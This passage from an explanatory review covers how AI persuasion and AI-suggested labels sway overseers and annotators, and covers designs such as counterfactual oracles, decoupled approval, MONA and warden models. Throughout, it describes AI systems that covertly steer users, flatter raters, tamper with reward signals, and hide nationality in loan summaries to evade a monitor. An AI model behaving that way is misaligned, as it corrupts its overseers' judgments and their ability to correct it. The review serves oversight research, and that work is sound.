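Other comparisons show a similar gap between experiments and ordinary life. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes a study in which conversations of about six minutes moved American voters' support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. Yet *Where is all the AI persuasion?*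 (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside studies, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology.

The eight-week result is encouraging for the fixed-standard assumption, because covert influence over weeks resembles what might wear down an overseer's standard. But the chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, which may not have been often. By contrast, an official who reviews flood plans reads about the same riverside district every working day and can't change the subject. The experiment also measured opinion on a policy, so even the 1-point shift may reflect changed beliefs about facts rather than a changed standard.

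An AI's instructions seem to matter more than any slant it has. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models told to argue for a side with the same models left to discuss politics naturally, and found a clear effect in the first case but no detectable effect in the second. This is mildly reassuring for amplification by imitation, which does not reward a model for spreading a slant it has inherited, but less so for reward modeling and debate.

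### Trust in an assistant that is always wrong

An overseer who works with the same AI for months might learn how far to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with questions about science, logic and probability that have a right answer. Participants answered 30 questions, discussed five of them with an adviser and answered those five again. In the first four conversations, the AI always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

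The table shows how often participants adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation. The first two rows come from separate experiments and concern a question the participant was unsure about. The last two come from a third experiment, in which the AI argued against the correct answer that the participant was most confident about.

| Fifth question | Feedback | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
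|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant right and confident | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant right and confident | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people learned to trust the unreliable assistant less. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no clear difference, and the gap between 38 and 48 percent could be due to chance. In the second experiment, participants rated the consistently wrong assistant as wrong more often than the consistently right one, but they followed its advice just as readily. The instructions had warned them that the assistant might be wrong and told them to think critically.

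In a fourth experiment, other participants replaced the AI as adviser in some conversations. People chose the adviser's assigned answer 83 percent of the time with the AI and 65 percent with a human, counting conversations in which they had already agreed. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, the figures were 83 and 50 percent. A good record helped the AI more than it helped the human advisers. By the fifth conversation, people accepted the AI's answer 90 percent of the time if it had been right in all four earlier ones and 55 percent if it had been right in two. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent. The human advisers were ordinary online participants who often had to defend an answer they thought was wrong, so the experiment is weak evidence of how an AI compares with an expert colleague.

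Participants in these experiments changed their factual answers, which doesn't undermine the fixed-standard assumption. But the results show that a person with an intact standard can keep accepting bad advice. The city's official is like the participants who got no feedback, since the storm that would test the plan may be thirty years away.

Confidence gave people some protection. Among participants who were 90 percent confident in their first answer, the AI was about 17 points more successful when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood. At 50 percent confidence, the difference was about one point. Debate relies on the truth having an advantage, and this result suggests that the advantage may be small when the judge knows little about the question. According to *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI made people less confident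 in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen those beliefs had no visible effect. The two studies suggest that an AI could make an overseer easier to mislead by first lowering their confidence, though neither tested this.

People may also give good ratings to an adviser that has misled them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options before and after consulting an AI. The decisions included which fitness tracker to buy and how to handle a fight with a friend. Some of the AI advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option. They moved preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 79 to 87 percent of participants still called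 these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5 percent for a neutral adviser. A reward model trained on such ratings would score the neutral adviser only slightly higher than the misleading ones.

### Persuasion towards the truth, and resistance to it

AI persuasion can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI systems discussed a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The AI could substantially lower belief in the theory by arguing against it, and substantially raise belief by arguing for it. The researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth, although arguing against the theory produced more of the large changes. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

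Later corrections reversed the false beliefs, which suggests that the AI had changed what people thought was true but left how they judged evidence largely intact. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information also made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and this protection did not depend on the listener noticing anything.

Warning people about AI has had mixed results. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief general warning helped people resist. In *Just the Facts*, however, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably reduce its effect on conspiracy beliefs. Suspicion can also keep people from learning. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,144 Americans to talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception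 they held. Those who had heard that the system was politically biased were harder to correct. An overseer who distrusts every AI report would likewise lose the help that recursive reward modeling is supposed to provide.

People may also argue less when they know they are talking to an AI. In experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed everyday questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI objected less and changed their minds more. They may have seen little point in arguing, since many people in pilot studies had described an AI's position as fixed.

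AI advice has little effect on some decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), a study of 572 people, participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. They preferred ChatGPT's advice to another person's, but neither kind of advice changed how much they donated. The amount at stake may help explain why this result differs from that of the Save the Children experiment, where people were dividing £1.

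### From the public to paid overseers

Developers can choose overseers who know the subject, but the evidence that knowledge protects people from AI persuasion is limited. In the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Even the better-informed participants were members of the public, so a hydrologist reviewing a flood plan might resist persuasion much better. Jones and colleagues also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Overseers can also look up records and ask coworkers, which Jones and colleagues did not allow their participants to do.

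Velez and colleagues are reassuring about elections partly because people are free to avoid a persuasive chatbot. Overseers don't have that protection, because they are paid to read what the AI writes. They are also exposed to the AI for longer than participants in any of these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues leave for future research the question of whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

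The participants also faced AI systems that had not been trained on their verdicts. Choosing the best of 12 replies added at most a few points, but reinforcement learning can search through far more outputs. How much harm it does depends heavily on the size of the initial effect. Suppose an AI at first writes plain and slanted flood plans equally often, the plans have equal merit, and the slanted ones win 51 percent of comparisons, a shift of 1 point. Under the idealized formula for reward modeling, training at β = 3 would raise slanted plans to 53 percent of the AI's output. If they won 71 percent of comparisons, a shift of 21 points, they would make up 94 percent.

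A shift in opinion about a policy is not the same as a preference between two plans, so the real figures could be quite different.

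## How AI suggestions change annotators' labels

Annotation software often shows an AI's suggested label, rating or advice, which the annotator then accepts or corrects. Psychologists have described several biases that could carry the AI's mistakes into the labels. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to overlook evidence against it. *Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and *confirmation bias* is the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. A suggestion might also make annotators more confident without changing their labels, or affect how they judge later items without AI help.

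### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions more accurately than the model or unaided people did. They suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and six co-authors re-examined the transcripts. People sent an average of 4.5 messages on factual-knowledge questions they answered correctly and 5.6 on those they answered incorrectly. They were most accurate when they sent no messages. Recchia and his co-authors suspect that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

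A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without checking any of the model's answers. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a person knows 20 of the answers, including 10 that the model gets wrong. By answering those 20 and copying the model on the other 80, the person scores 80. If a better model gets 95 right, including all 20 that the person knows, the person copies all five of its mistakes and scores 95, the same as the model alone.

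The transcripts are only suggestive, since harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers. But the pattern did not appear in a second task, where people answered questions about stories too long to read in the time allowed. They had no knowledge of their own to rely on, so the strategy would not have helped.

The researchers then ran a pilot with 192 people, using questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Few of the participants could answer these questions. Each question had two possible answers. People guessed, chatted with GPT-3.5 and answered again. They were right 55 percent of the time before the chat and 69 percent after it. The model alone scored 75 percent, so people would have done better by copying its answer. Another group first read the model's arguments for both answers and scored 73 percent, which is not clearly different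 from the model's score.

According to the longer version of *Confirmation bias*, the paired arguments made people less inclined to follow the model and more accurate when it was wrong, although the researchers had not planned the accuracy comparison. People reached the right answer in 72 cases where the model's answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. In another 20, the model had supported the right answer during the chat. Some people therefore checked the model's claims, but not often enough to outperform it.

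### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

In the main experiment, people had more time and could look for evidence elsewhere. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom answered 48 questions on the same subjects. They first estimated how likely each answer was, then read GPT-4's answer and explanation and revised their estimate. They were told that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75 percent of the questions. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online, without using other AI systems, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

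Final accuracy was 74 percent without the research questions and 73 percent with them, so neither group did better than it would have by accepting every GPT-4 answer. Reading GPT-4's answer made people more confident in it, and doing research increased their confidence further, even when the answer was wrong, though the overall increase was smaller for wrong answers.

Many people treated a lack of contrary evidence as support. One wrote of a wrong answer about the law of evidence, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." But someone without legal training might not find such reasoning in 20 minutes even if it exists. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39 percent of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

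A city official could make the same mistake when checking a flood plan's claim that an old river wall is sound. In an hour of searching, the official might find several favorable inspection reports and miss the one that mentions cracks. Everyone who did research in the experiment had already seen the AI's answer, so the results don't show how much of the added confidence came from seeing it first.

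### Evidence with and without a verdict

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), also at Google DeepMind, tested which kinds of help avoid this. Raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level.

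The fact-checker was right on 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1 percent for individual raters working alone. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right on only 60.5 percent, compared with 71.3 percent for a majority vote of unaided raters. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the others raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

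The researchers then gave raters different parts of the fact-checker's report on these harder sentences. When the AI was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent without help. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79 percent of the time when the AI was right, and did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. A majority vote of raters with this help brought overall accuracy to 91.3 percent. Showing raters a case for each verdict neither helped nor hurt them, possibly because they ignored both.

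The benefit disappeared as raters gained experience. In a later round, unaided raters scored 82.7 percent on the full set of sentences. The quotations no longer helped raters with the harder sentences, and showing raters the AI's full report, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

An AI's verdict may do less harm when people can quickly check the evidence for it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt cases in which the creditor asks for a judgment because the debtor has not responded. Sixty-six law students checked whether each file met a list of legal requirements, such as proof of the date of the last payment. Some also saw an AI's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the file.

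Students with AI help were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9 percent less time. Their confidence rose by about 2 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. They sometimes accepted wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes. They scored slightly higher than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, but this difference was not statistically significant.

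The court task may have gone better than the fact-checking one because a quotation from the file was often enough to answer the question. An official could also use a quotation to confirm that a flood plan states its rainfall assumption. But to judge whether that assumption is realistic, the official would need records that the AI may not have quoted.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews studies of tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend or miss a court date. Judges frequently override these tools, which have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The review finds little evidence on when overriding improves decisions. Most of the tools use simple statistical formulas, so the findings may not apply to a language model that can generate arguments for its recommendations.

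### Suggested labels for subjective questions

Many annotation tasks have no single right answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations, mostly about COVID-19 vaccination in New York. Five people labeled each excerpt, choosing from a list of themes such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". When annotators saw no suggestions, 40 percent of GPT-4's labels were also chosen by a majority of the five. When other annotators saw GPT-4's labels first, that share rose to between 81 and 87 percent, depending on how the screen displayed the labels. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8 percent to between 28 and 38 percent.

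Suggestions did not make annotators faster. With them, annotators reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but they did no better on questions that tested it. The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the data. Unaided annotators found four excerpts in which people said they based their vaccine decisions on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's labels found nineteen.

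Without an answer key, we cannot tell which set of labels is better, and GPT-4 may have identified themes that people missed. But the second set is not an independent check on GPT-4. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against each set using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and unnecessary labels. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the first set and 0.79 against the second.

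People may also accept wrong suggestions because correcting them takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions taken from company reports. People accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct the errors they flagged. Those with favorable attitudes to AI also missed more errors than skeptics. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment does not show how well people would have done without them.

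### Why agreement stops revealing mistakes

Developers often have several annotators label the same item, take the majority label and treat agreement as a sign of quality. But if the annotators all see the same AI suggestion, they may make the same mistakes, which voting cannot remove.

Suppose annotators mark 1,000 homes as either safe or at risk of flooding. Working alone, each annotator mislabels 20 percent of the homes, and their mistakes are independent. Then an AI that mislabels 100 of the homes suggests a label for each one. 80 percent of the time, annotators accept the suggestion without checking it. Otherwise, they judge as they did before.

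| Expected result for 1,000 homes | Working alone | With AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by one annotator | 200 | 120 |
| Agreement between two annotators | 68% | 90% |
| Mistakes by a majority of three | 104 | 97 |
| Mistakes by a majority of fifteen | 4 | 100 |
| Mistakes on which all three agree | 8 | 59 |

With AI suggestions, individual annotators are more accurate and agree far more often. But the majority label of three annotators is hardly more accurate than before, and the majority label of fifteen is much less accurate. If the city asks an expert to check only the homes on which three annotators disagree, the expert will never see 59 mistakes, compared with 8 without the suggestions.

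Beck and colleagues note that some studies have used agreement between annotators as evidence that AI-suggested labels are good. This problem undermines that evidence. Weighting votes by confidence, which UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists for study, might make the problem worse if suggestions raise confidence more than accuracy. Voting can still work well when annotators see the same evidence instead of the same suggested verdict. When Jain and colleagues showed raters only search results and quotations, individual raters judged about 75 percent of the harder sentences correctly, and majority votes were correct on about 85 percent.

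To measure how often annotators wrongly follow an AI, researchers also need labels they can trust. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), a study of medical images, participants appeared to follow the AI's mistakes in 15.6 percent of cases when the researchers used the dataset's original labels as the answer key. Dropping 23 ambiguous images lowered the figure to 11.4 percent. Participants had copied both missed disease and false alarms from the AI when judged by the original labels, but only missed disease when judged by an independent panel's labels.

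### Preferences that depend on the question

The order of the options and the wording of the question can affect labels even without an AI suggestion. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned its position as a reason.

Wu tested whether annotators would notice if their choices were swapped. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and explained their preferences. On some trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They noticed only 9 percent of these swaps. One person chose a response that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the other response, which said that Lucifer was a planet.

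The swap came after the choice, so it changed people's account of their preference, not the original label. Reward modeling does not normally swap responses, and the 91 percent of swaps that went unnoticed does not estimate how many labels are wrong. But an official might well agree if an AI assistant misreported their earlier choices and asked them to confirm.

Wu also trained reward models on data with some of the labels reversed. Reversing 10 percent at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a routine check could easily miss. Reversing 30 percent did far more damage when the reversed labels came from the closest comparisons than when they came from the clearest. This is worrying because annotators are probably easiest to sway when two responses seem about equally good.

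Developers can also shift annotators' choices on purpose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the scoring rules of a simple driving game and had them compare short stretches of play. People can compare these by the points each earned or by how good the driver's decisions were. The two criteria can conflict, just as buying a lottery ticket may be a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

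Showing people the relevant score for each stretch, or training them to use one of the two methods, moved their choices towards the corresponding method. Changing the question had a smaller effect. Asking which path had better immediate outcomes shifted choices significantly towards points, but asking which path reflected better decision-making did not shift them significantly towards decision quality. The training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people in each group.

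The researchers wanted to change how people applied the game's scoring rules while keeping the rules the same, and reward models trained on the new choices usually performed better. But the training changed people's rules of reasoning, which are part of their standard. An AI that decides which figures to show beside each flood plan might change an official's standard in a similar way without anyone intending it.

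### Judgments made before seeing the AI's answer

One way to reduce anchoring is to have annotators record their own answer before they see the AI's. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found that this does not fully protect later answers from anchoring.

In one experiment, 50 people saw groups of twelve faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time. An AI trained on these answers chose it 65 percent of the time. New participants then judged 300 groups. For each group, they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's answer, and decided whether to change their own. Their initial answers were "more sad" 61 percent of the time in the last block of trials with the AI, up from about 50 percent before they had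 seen any of its answers. Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the AI's did not show this increase.

Both the AI's stronger bias and people's beliefs about AI seem to have increased participants' bias. When the researchers said that the AI's answers came from a person, participants' bias still grew, but by less.

In a second task, people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, again before seeing an algorithm's estimate. After working with an algorithm that overestimated the share, they overestimated it slightly themselves. After they worked with an accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points.

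In both tasks, contact with an AI changed how people judged new items on their own. In the face task, the AI gave them no information about the next group of faces, so their threshold for calling a group sad probably moved. This resembles a change in the overseer's standard more than accepting a single suggestion does. The change might have been reasonable, since people who trusted the AI could have thought they were learning to do the task correctly. The main experiments measured judgments during or shortly after contact with the AI, so they do not show how long the changes last.

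Annotators may not be able to report such changes. In the dot task, the biased algorithm influenced people's estimates as much as the accurate one, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

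## Training designs that limit the AI's influence on the verdict

Annotators who record their own answer before seeing the AI's can still drift towards its bias on later items. Researchers have therefore also tried changing the training, by altering which verdicts count as reward and what an AI can gain by influencing the verdicts. They have tested most of these designs only in small simulated tasks.

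### Verdicts from people who never saw the answer

The surest way to get an independent label is to hide the AI's output from whoever supplies the label. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, apply this to an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. Suppose the city asks an oracle what it will cost to repair an old river wall. Usually the official reads the estimate, but only after the oracle has shut down with no reward. Occasionally, at random, an *erasure* hides the estimate from everyone. An automated system then waits for the real bill and rewards the oracle for accuracy:

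reward = I · S(F, o)

Here I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the actual cost, o is the estimate, and S is a scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², that gives the highest expected score for honestly reporting the average cost the oracle expects. Because only hidden answers earn reward, the oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its prediction. It gains nothing from a self-fulfilling estimate or a message that manipulates the reader.

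In a small experiment, a counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only for predictions that stay hidden, predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If investors didn't see the prediction, the company earned a fixed amount. If they did, it earned 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 when the oracle predicted 6. The oracle's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. An oracle rewarded for published predictions could have been exactly right by predicting 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle is less accurate on published predictions because it predicts profits as if no one will see the prediction.

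The guarantee holds only if the oracle cannot manipulate the scoring system and the question still gets settled when the oracle's answer is hidden. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone must try the treatment even when the answer is erased. Nobody can then ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would be predicting a world that the second had influenced. This last condition is hard to meet when the label is a human judgment. For example, city staff who never see the planning AI's estimate may still ask a chatbot for one.

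Everitt and colleagues draw the design as two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't, and attach the reward only to the second. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that erases answers only in the model the AI uses for planning, so people don't have to discard real ones.

Christiano proposed a similar arrangement for human oversight, called a human in the counterfactual loop. Whenever the system needs feedback, it consults a person with a small probability, such as one in 100,000. Whether or not it consults anyone, it acts on its prediction of what the person would say. At that rate, ten million decisions would produce about 100 consultations, so people could spend a long time on each. Christiano argues that if the system predicts people well, any failure comes either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake that would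 also have occurred with a person in charge.

*Approval directed agents*, an essay on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an agent built around such predictions. The agent estimates how highly the overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. It acts only on ideas that look good to both itself and the overseer, so the less capable of the two limits the quality of its decisions. According to the essay, the agent's failures should be mild. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, for example, the agent should become careless too, but it should not start working against the overseer.

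But an overseer may rate an action highly because they misunderstand it, and an agent that searches for high ratings could find such actions. Hiding the AI's influence therefore does not prevent the agent from selecting actions that the overseer misjudges. The essay suggests that the overseer should also approve the agent's internal steps, so that a search for misunderstood actions would itself need approval. Both designs also require the overseer to consider a proposed action, and the proposal could mislead them.

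### Rating an action that the AI did not choose to carry out

In ordinary training, an AI acts and a person then rates that action, which may already have influenced the person. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action the AI takes from the action the person rates. At each step, the AI draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out the first, the person rates the second, and training uses that rating to make the second action more or less likely.

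For example, each morning the AI might send the official either a plain progress report or the same report with a letter praising the official's judgment. On reflection, the official would rate the plain report 6 and the version with the letter 4, because the letter wastes time. But the praise puts the official in a good mood, which adds 3 points to every rating that day. In ordinary training, the plain report scores 6 and the version with the letter scores 7, so the AI learns to flatter.

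Under decoupled approval, the official rates a description of a separately drawn action:

| Action carried out | Rating of the plain report | Rating of the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 6 | 4 |
| Letter | 9 | 7 |

If the AI carries out each action half the time, the plain report averages 7.5 and the letter 5.5. The plain report is still 2 points ahead, so training favors it. Uesato and colleagues prove the general result that if the action carried out adds the same amount to the rating of every action, the average training update is the same as it would be with uncorrupted ratings. The design stops an action from affecting its own reward through the official's mood.

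Decoupling still lets the rated item influence its own rating. Suppose one of the flood plans the official is rating contains the misleading map with the missing streets. The official has to read the plan to rate it. If the plan deserves a 4 and the map adds 3 points, the plan scores 7 regardless of what the AI carried out that day, and beats an honest plan that scores 6. Decoupling therefore does little to limit the influence of a chatbot whose action is the text that people rate.

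The proof also excludes "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise only their own ratings. Suppose the letter doesn't affect the official's mood but argues that such letters show respect, which adds 3 points to ratings of letters only. If the AI sends the letter with probability q, letters get an average rating of 4 + 3q, which exceeds the plain report's 6 only when q is above two-thirds. Training would therefore eliminate the letters if the AI rarely sent them at first, but reinforce them if it already sent them more than two-thirds of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantee could still hold if such actions are rare enough, but they have not proved it.

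The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples and its feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks it could move. An ordinary agent tampered with the blocks in 78 percent of episodes and collected almost no apples. The best decoupled agent tampered in 6 percent, the same rate as an agent whose rewards were secure, and did nearly as well at the task. The same agent without decoupling tampered in 18 percent, so much of the improvement over the ordinary agent came from using approval and looking only one step ahead.

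The researchers also tried penalizing an ordinary agent whenever a detector flagged tampering. The agent learned to move each block a little at a time and still tampered in 84 percent of episodes. The approval signal in these experiments came from a network trained on secure rewards, so the experiments tested interference with feedback, not whether raters are misled by what they rate.

### Learning what the official wants without steering it

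An AI that learns its goal while acting may be able to choose what it learns. The main example in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking offers a reward of 10 and medicine 1. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child can choose the easier goal by asking the mother. A learning process that allows this is *riggable*. A planning AI could do the same if it could choose between asking an official who cares mostly about cost and one who cares mostly about homes.

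If the parents always agree, the child can only find out what they think. The process is then *uninfluenceable*, which means the goal depends on facts about the world, and the AI's actions affect only how much it learns about those facts.

An AI that cannot shift the expected result can still gain by influencing which reward it gets. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the reward for a white win with the reward for a black win, but not the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward still has a 50 percent chance of applying, so the expected result is unchanged. But the AI would choose the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

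*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways to remove an AI's incentive to influence its feedback. In one, the AI evaluates all future outcomes by its current reward function and plans as though that function will never change. It then gains nothing by influencing future ratings, as long as the reward function affects the world only through the AI's own actions. In another, the AI treats feedback as evidence about a preference it cannot change. This gives it an incentive to keep the feedback informative, but it might seek information in unwelcome ways, such as forcefully interrogating the user. Designers must also specify how feedback relates to the true preference, and a mistake could lead the AI to dismiss valid corrections.

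A third design uses the reward function that the user would have arrived at if the AI had followed a safe default policy. For the flood plan, the default might be to send the official only tables of measurements. If the AI's actual reports taught the official to discount the riverside district, the AI would still be rewarded by the standard the official would have formed from the tables alone. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of agent may also disregard a real update that would not have happened under the default. For example, the AI would ignore the official's change of mind if it came from an old record that only the AI had found.

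*Path-specific objectives* generalize several of these designs, including decoupled approval and training against a frozen model of a person's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world *delicate* if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, as a person's political beliefs may be. They score each action a as though the delicate part, Z, had developed as it would have under a default action:

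score(a) = U(a, Z under the default)

In one toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. If the points are calculated as if the person stays on the path, pushing them earns nothing, so the agent goes the long way. It still takes the short route if the person ends up in the river by accident.

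Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments generally can't measure the needed comparison once the AI acts over several steps, so designers would need a simulator or further assumptions. A simulator of how an official's values develop would be hard to build and even harder to check.

### Rewarding one step at a time

An AI can influence a verdict over several steps. For example, it might first propose the storm that the city will use to test a plan, then write the plan. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the plan's eventual score, so the AI can learn to propose a mild storm.

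Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Training at each step maximizes only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. A mild storm now earns reward only if the overseer thinks it is a good test. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent no longer has an instrumental control incentive over later states and rewards, but it still has one over the present approval. The AI could therefore try to convince the official that the mild storm is realistic.

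In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, and its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but did better on the good tests.

In another experiment, the model summarized loan applications and then decided each one from its summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The ordinarily trained model hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one example, it presented the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality sharply reduced that model's performance but had no effect on the MONA model. The MONA model did about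 as well as possible without using nationality.

The protection depends on the overseer approving steps by how sensible they look, not by how they turn out. When the researchers approved each summary based on the decision a frozen model made from it, the hidden signals returned. The overseer also can't safely rely on just any expert to make the forecast. Traders in a prediction market, for example, might notice the hidden nationality and forecast a high score without ever explaining why.

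MONA also keeps the AI from learning good strategies that the overseer cannot recognize. The paper's example is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and preferred better monitoring instead.

### Training and warning the judge

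Training can also make the overseer harder to mislead. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who learned the right answer after each conversation became less willing to follow an unreliable assistant. The city doesn't know how new flood plans will turn out, but it could train officials on old plans whose results are known. That would help more with mistakes people ordinarily make than with those an AI finds by searching. Training can also change the standard people judge by, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did on purpose when they taught people a particular way to compare stretches of driving.

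A structured evaluation would have the official score the rainfall assumption, the homes protected and the cost separately before seeing the AI's recommendation or giving an overall verdict. An attractive map would then be less likely to influence the official's other judgments. But the list of items to score, like the helpers' reports in recursive reward modeling, would have to cover everything that matters. Irving's version of debate instead leaves some of the judge's errors uncorrected and tolerates a small fraction of wrong answers.

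Another option is to give the overseer a second AI that watches for manipulation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to make four decisions after discussing each with an AI: whom to hire, which files an AI could access, which business strategy to present and where to invest. In two of the four conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with high fees. In half of the experiment's conditions, a "warden" model read the conversation and could warn the person privately, but could not block anything.

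People's decisions matched the adversarial AI's goal 65.4 percent of the time without the warden and 30.4 percent of the time with it. The reduction was 45 percentage points for investments, 39 for file access, 38 for the business strategy and 19 for hiring, though the hiring result was not statistically significant. The warden was a weaker model than the adversary, which is encouraging for the oversight of more capable systems. In simulations with AI systems in place of people, wardens cut the adversary's success rate from 34.7 to 12.3 percent. The rate was 13.5 percent with weak wardens and 10.8 percent with strong ones.

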